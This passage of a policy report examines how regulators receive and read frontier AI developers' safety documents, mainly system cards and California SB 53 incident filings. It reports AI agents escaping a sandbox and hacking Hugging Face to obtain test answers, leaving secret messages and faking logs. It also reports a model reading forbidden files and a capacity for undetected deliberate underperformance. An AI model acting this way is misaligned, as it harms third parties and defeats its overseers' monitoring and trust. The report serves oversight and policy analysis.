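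Even if the regulator does not read a disclosure, managers still have to examine their own company to prepare it. This may be the most dependable of the remaining effects, because it does not require anyone to catch the company. It does depend on the disclosure requiring work that the company would not otherwise have done. If engineers have already run the tests and a lawyer merely summarises them, the managers learn nothing. Confidentiality may even help, since a company can describe its weaknesses more frankly when competitors and journalists will not see them.

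Liability also still disciplines firms when disclosures are confidential, but less strongly, because journalists, short sellers and competitors cannot compare the statements with what they know. Exposure then depends on officials, whistleblowers and later investigations. For liability to work, the law has to punish false statements, and the form has to require claims specific enough to be shown false.

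Companies will keep thinking their filings might be read only if they know that officials sometimes read filings closely. If a regulator picks one filing in ten at random for a full review, a company that files every quarter has about a 34 percent chance of at least one review within a year, and 88 percent within five years. If the regulator never asks a question, companies will eventually work out that nobody is reading.

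## The length and variety of frontier AI safety documents

Unlike confidential Form PF filings, most of frontier AI developers' safety documents are public, so researchers and journalists can read them even if officials do not. But the documents are long, new ones appear every few weeks, and each company organizes them differently.

### What a developer publishes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes severe risks in several kinds of document. Its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, explains how the company tests for and manages catastrophic risks. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The company also publishes risk reports, and system cards that describe the tests, risks and safeguards of particular models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, write their own reports.

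Officials often need more than one of these documents to follow an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two sets of safeguards, the looser one for vetted users. Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in this card from "very low" to "low". The card only updates the argument in an August risk report, and the public copy of that report is redacted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relies partly on an earlier document, the company's assessment of Claude Fable 5.

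Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was 120 pages long. The card for Fable 5 was 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the Fable 5.1 card is probably much shorter than that, since its last listed section begins on page 210.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also expanded its system cards. The section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) begins on page 6 of the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and on page 19 of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the 2026 card, about 50 pages on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning follow that section, and the assessment of severe risks starts only on page 71. The 2025 document was more compact partly because it was an update to an earlier card.

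The order of sections also changes from one system card to the next. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that ten weeks after the GPT-6 card, OpenAI moved severe risks near the front of its next card, with biology on pages 7 to 22. A biologist who reads AI system cards has to find the right section each time, whereas an FDA toxicologist can go straight to module 4 of any drug application.

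Documents also arrive quickly. OpenAI issued three smaller cards between those for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
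| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (update) | 7 October | 34 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra (addendum) | 26 October | 19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind-6 (addendum) | 30 October | 4 |
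| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 18 |

The table leaves out some of Anthropic's models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the company's true intervals are shorter.

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI listed six changes to the GPT-6 card in its first four weeks. One corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and two added appendices about other products. A day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model, among other corrections. It also corrected the model name on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publication. The change logs help, but an official who cites a card has to record the version.

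The volume is still small compared with what other regulators receive. At an ordinary reading speed, a 319-page card takes less than six and a half hours to read, and ten would take eight working days. An authority with a few capable readers could read every card these two companies publish. Understanding the tests and comparing the companies' results would take much longer.

Other developers have sometimes published much less, or published it late. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was six pages long, in April 2025, about three weeks after the model became available. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper mainly about training methods and benchmark scores, and added safety tests to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September. An authority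 may therefore receive too little information from some companies and too much from others.

### Two assessments of biological risk

Help with biological weapons should be one of the easier risks to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI both divide it into two levels and place their leading models between the two levels. For OpenAI, the table uses the conclusion quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the company's April 2025 wording of the thresholds.

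| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | High: gives such a person meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Higher threshold | CB-2: could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human intervention |
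| Tests | Exercises with people, and automated tests for each threshold | Separate tests for each threshold, plus exploratory ones |
| Versions tested | Final version unless the card states otherwise, with or without safeguards | Outside evaluators tested several versions with different safeguards |
| Safeguards | Strict for the public, looser for vetted life scientists | Training to refuse dangerous requests, plus classifiers that screen for them |
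| Conclusion | Meets CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty | Meets High |

The lower thresholds are similar, but OpenAI's specifies a baseline and Anthropic's summary of CB-1 does not. Suppose 2 percent of novices could make a known weapon with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with existing chatbots, and 12 percent with a new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 2 over existing chatbots. Two companies using different baselines could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

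The higher thresholds differ more. A model that ran an automated laboratory and made a known pathogen without human help could reach OpenAI's Critical level but not necessarily CB-2, which concerns the expertise needed for new weapons. "Between the two levels" therefore means a different range of ability at each company. Even within one company, capabilities can improve without a change in level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated the company's July models as High. GPT-6.2 had the same label in November, although OpenAI had released a stronger flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in between.

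It is also unclear which test results would move a model up a level. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which people worked with the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus task thought it would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available. Yet no report from such exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with Anthropic's decision not to apply CB-2 but complains that readers cannot tell what kind of higher number would have triggered it.

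OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests it uses to assess each threshold. Some of its other biology tests are new. One of the new ones, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. Because the results are private, the model cannot have seen them in training, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

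Scores on tests with the same name may not be comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI both list a test of whether a model can predict which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package DNA. An official could compare the scores only after confirming that the companies used the same examples and scoring rules, and gave their models similar tools and numbers of attempts. One company's scores are also difficult to compare over time. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 card that results from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its tests and graders change.

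The result of a safety test depends as much on the version of the model as on the test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, compared several versions in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). They had the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio asked them for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version without the external classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

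A sentence such as "GPT-6.2 refuses to help with screening evasion" could therefore be true or false, depending on the version. SecureBio also tested a version with neither kind of biological safeguard, which helps measure what the model knows but shows little about what the public can get from it. An official would want the results for both versions. Timing also matters. SecureBio received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, but published its summary only on 2 December.

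A low score may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when adversarial tests pushed it to evade its monitors. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns an ability and the second concerns observed behaviour, but brief summaries could easily make them look contradictory.

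### Scoring the frameworks against common criteria

Comparing companies' safety frameworks takes considerable work. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which required 780 separate judgements. For each judgement, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for decisions.

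The criteria follow practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well, a company would have to state the maximum risk it accepts, as a probability and severity of harm, and pair measurable warning signs with measurable safeguards. For example, if a model's score on a weapons test passed a certain level, the safeguards would have to meet a stated standard, and the company would pause development or deployment until they did.

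No company came close to meeting all the criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined score was 75 percent. Governance may be the easiest part to improve, because companies can copy arrangements such as internal audits from other industries without waiting for better AI tests.

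Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or promised to consider a step "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or simply lowered the company's commitments.

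These percentages measure companies' written commitments, not how safe the companies are. A careful company with a vague document would score lower than a company that ignored a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues looked mainly for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work that supplied the benchmark, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Vague wording is still a problem whatever the weights, because officials cannot show that a company broke a promise to do what it thought appropriate.

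The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing facts about their flagship models, such as training data, computing power and use after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive. A company can earn points for openness about its data while publishing little about severe risks, so a regulator could not use the index as a ranking of safety.

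### Proposed common formats

In an early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggested that only governments receive details of how companies train and deploy their models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, because a description of a training technique may reveal both how a company makes a model safe and how it makes the model capable.

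STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses on how companies report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a three-page template. They intended it to help developers write reports and outsiders check whether a report contains enough detail.

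Under STREAM, a developer should explain how a test relates to a real threat, which version of the model it tested, how it tried to get the model's best performance, how well people do on the same test, and how the result affected the developer's conclusion. Complete answers would resolve much of the confusion about model versions and triggering scores in the biology comparison. The companies' thresholds would still differ, however, and a developer could follow the whole standard while using a test that no competitor uses.

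The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form, where developers enter more basic facts such as a model's name, release date, size, training data, computing power and energy use. The form indicates which items are for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or businesses that build products with the model. Most of these items suit strictly defined fields, like those for dates and amounts in XBRL.

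The form does not cover tests for severe risks. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter describe those tests in a separate report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it did not commit to using the form, and Meta declined to sign any of the code.

Apparently nobody has tested whether STREAM or the EU form helps readers. Researchers could run such a test cheaply by giving one group of officials a developer's ordinary account of a biology test and another group the same results in the STREAM template. They would plant the same errors in both versions and count how many each group found.

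### Reasons for long and varied documents

Detail in system cards helps outsiders check developers' claims. A few days after publishing the GPT-6 card, for instance, OpenAI explained more clearly which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. A model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving as well elsewhere, so readers need this information to interpret the score. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company rated the incident low severity, and a shorter card might well have left it out.

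Regular readers want detail but cannot read all of it closely. The reviewer of the 319-page Fable 5 card admits skipping parts, yet the review *GPT-5.6* calls OpenAI's card a light read that lacks much of what Anthropic's cards contain. A short summary that points to the full evidence, as in a drug application, would give readers both brevity and detail. The Fable 5.1 card opens with a four-page summary, although Anthropic chooses its contents.

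Longer documents cannot replace access to the model. SecureBio found the missing refusals by testing GPT-6.2, and an official who read only OpenAI's description of the safeguards could not have found them.

Variety is useful while testing methods are immature, because even good tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Anthropic treated one result on influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the model had apparently reached the top of the scale and partly because the test used simulated people. If a regulator had fixed the list of tests in 2024, many of today's cards would be full of near-perfect scores that reveal little about the newest models.

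This is a good reason to let developers change their tests, but not to let them rearrange sections or omit which version they tested. When a test changes, developers can help readers follow the change by reporting the same model's results on both the old and new tests. OpenAI did this in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the card.

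## Who receives and reads AI developers' filings in California and elsewhere

Developers publish their system cards and safety frameworks, but they send some safety information only to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, created two confidential filings: a report of a critical safety incident, and a summary of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Both go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also works on disaster recovery and seismic safety.

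### What California collects

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database.

| Filing | Deadline | Does Cal OES have to review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
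| Incident report from a member of the public | None | No, but it may |
| Large developer's summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The law sets no such duty |

The incident form has to cover only the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES can ask for more, but the law does not require the model's name or version or a description of the safeguards in place.

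If an incident puts lives at imminent risk, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be Cal OES, which must review incidents, so Cal OES could learn of the most urgent ones after other authorities do.

The law sets no time limit for Cal OES's review and does not require it to reply. A developer can release its next model while the review is pending. The attorney general, not Cal OES, can seek penalties for violations, so Cal OES may have to pass a useful report to the attorney general before the state acts on it.

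Both kinds of filing are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need may see reports on internal use. Outsiders will get anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

People outside government read the documents that developers have to publish. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports,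 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists and watchdogs cannot check the filings that developers submit confidentially.

### The staff who read them

The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California State Senate. Those figures cover everything from emergency communications to grants for crime victims, so they can't be used to estimate how many of its staff can interpret a report about an AI model.

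Developers submit their filings through an online portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The center, a unit of Cal OES, normally shares intelligence about cyberattacks and helps coordinate the response. Its staff are therefore likely to understand a report about hacking better than one about biological weapons or a deceptive model. The SEC had the same difficulty when it sent specialists in front-running to examine Madoff.

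In August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, the centre was still writing its procedures for responding to reports and deciding which agencies to involve. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director responsible for the centre, described this work to legislators at a hearing on 10 August (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

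### Missing reports instead of a flood

Cal OES seems to have received few reports from AI developers in the first year, whereas banks file millions of suspicious activity reports, partly to protect themselves. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had reached the portal. Snow did not give a number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, but that OpenAI's had not met the law's threshold.

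That incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking, and ran them in an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

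OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for a California State Assembly hearing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

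Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations because a test environment had an internet connection by mistake. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

### Whether the law covered the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
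- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

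The first three do not fit the Hugging Face attack, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries, or damage near $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking.

There is also evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the episode also demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

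The state's reading is therefore plausible, but other readings are possible, and Snow gave it before METR published these findings in late August. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. John Lindsay, OpenAI's representative at the hearing, would not give the incident a legal classification until the company had finished investigating.

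The attorney general has since served an investigative subpoena. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several other states. They warn that talk of rogue agents diverts investigators from managers' decisions. California's incident form could have the same effect, because none of its four required items concerns what managers knew.

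A mandatory report in July might have added little, because OpenAI published its account on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, and the law would have allowed it 15 days from discovery. An earlier warning would have been much more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack, and Snow told legislators that the company had observed similar behaviour from its agents in the preceding weeks. The law does not require developers to report such near misses unless they meet the test for deception.

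The summaries of internal risk could in principle fill this gap, because they cover unreleased models. But a developer only has to summarise its own assessments, so if it had not recognised the danger, the state would not have learned of it from the summary.

Another gap is that SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold for frontier models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in the company's three cases was not a frontier model.

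All of these disclosures were voluntary. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed, so the first annual report could list very few incidents even if many occurred.

### Proposals for wider reporting

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

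That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's three cases. It would leave out a model that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody, even though such escapes are the early warnings a safety regulator should want most. The day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disclosed that a model had escaped and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

A much broader definition would again risk overwhelming Cal OES with reports. Anthropic found three serious cases in 141,000 logs, or one in 47,000. If developers had to report every log in which a model exceeded its instructions, Cal OES could receive thousands of trivial reports for each break-in.

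In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state set baseline safety standards, order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are still recommendations, and the governor's announcement gives no estimate of the staff Cal OES would need to handle the extra reports.

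*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork for SB 53 with an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, identifies triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also argues that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

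The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how few candidates the state and the AI companies have. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

A common format would make it easier to connect reports from different places. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a framework for reporting AI incidents with 29 criteria, including the type and severity of harm and the system involved. Most of the criteria are optional, so reporters can leave out important details, as happened with lot numbers in the FDA's infant formula reports. In an AI incident report, the closest equivalent to a lot number is probably the model's version.

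### Paying somebody else to check

Two recently signed California laws would move some of the checking outside the government. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

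A verification organisation could employ biologists, security researchers and machine-learning engineers whom Cal OES would struggle to hire, and it could test a model as well as read the developer's filing. Officials would then read the verifier's findings instead of several hundred pages from the developer.

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers, so the independence standards matter. Relying on verifiers' conclusions, like relying on AI summaries, could also erode officials' own expertise. The state would still need a few people who could repeat part of an assessment and argue about the result.

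### New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's, and Snow described both as very similar to SB 53. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A dedicated office is an advantage because its staff can gain experience with the same few companies. The deadline is shorter than California's, but this helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition.

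In the European Union, companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have two to 15 days to report, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

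The EU reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the root cause and the company's corrective action, which is more than California's four items. They also take more reading, because an incident that takes 12 weeks to resolve could produce about five documents, whereas California requires one and lets the developer amend it. The code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closer than California's rules to covering the Hugging Face attack, although at least one of the models involved was not yet on the market.

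Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to the news outlet Transformer. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.

| | Who receives the information | What happens if officials are late |
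|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | The model stays in use |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The model stays in use |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and national authorities | The model stays in use |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The release waits, unless the rules treat silence as approval |

Only the approval rule would give developers a reason to press the regulator for an answer, as drug applicants press the FDA, because under the other three systems a company loses nothing when its report goes unread.

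Federal rules could also reduce what California receives. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then comply by following the federal standards, even if those did not require reports to California. Cal OES would have less to read, but might no longer hear directly from developers about incidents in the state.

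### An illustrative estimate of the reading

This estimate is for an authority that wants to read everything from five large developers. The numbers of documents, their lengths and the review times are assumptions. The time for plain reading is based on 300 words a page and 250 words a minute. Full review includes checking the reasoning, comparing the document with earlier ones and questioning the developer. It takes 40 hours for a system card, 20 for a framework, 10 for a summary of internal risk and 25 for an incident report.

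| Document | Number a year | Pages each | Plain reading (hours) | Full review (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | 30 | 150 | 90 | 1,200 |
| Revised safety frameworks | 5 | 40 | 4 | 100 |
| Summaries of internal risk | 20 | 20 | 8 | 200 |
| Incident reports | 20 | 5 | 2 | 500 |
| Total | 75 | | 104 | 2,000 |

One person could read all of the filings in under three weeks and review them fully in about a year. But an authority would need several people, because nobody is an expert in all of virology, hacking and machine learning. A single reviewer may also fall ill or leave, as did the employee who posted the EPA's chemical risk notices.

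The total depends mostly on how broadly the law defines an incident. If a wider definition produced 2,000 incident reports a year, or slightly more than one a day from each company, reviewing them all fully would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for 25 people. If officials instead skimmed every report in six minutes and fully reviewed one in 50, the incident reports would take 1,200 hours and the total workload would be 2,700. A small office could still manage that, provided officials picked the right 40 reports to review fully.

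### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also examine a company from the inside instead of reading documents it sends them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

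If METR's six staff work full time, they will spend about 12,000 hours a year inside Anthropic, six times the estimate for fully reviewing five companies' documents. They can also ask for a log that no system card mentions or question an engineer the same day, while a filing contains only what the developer thought to include or the form required.

METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows why the terms of access matter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem afterwards. Their report included very little about the company's management, though it described the agents in detail.

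Bank examiners work for the government and banks must admit them, whereas the AI evaluators need the developers' consent and cannot order a company to change anything. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would come closer to the banking model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the expertise that evaluators gain inside the companies will build up mainly at nonprofits such as METR, and Cal OES will benefit only if its staff read and understand what the evaluators publish.
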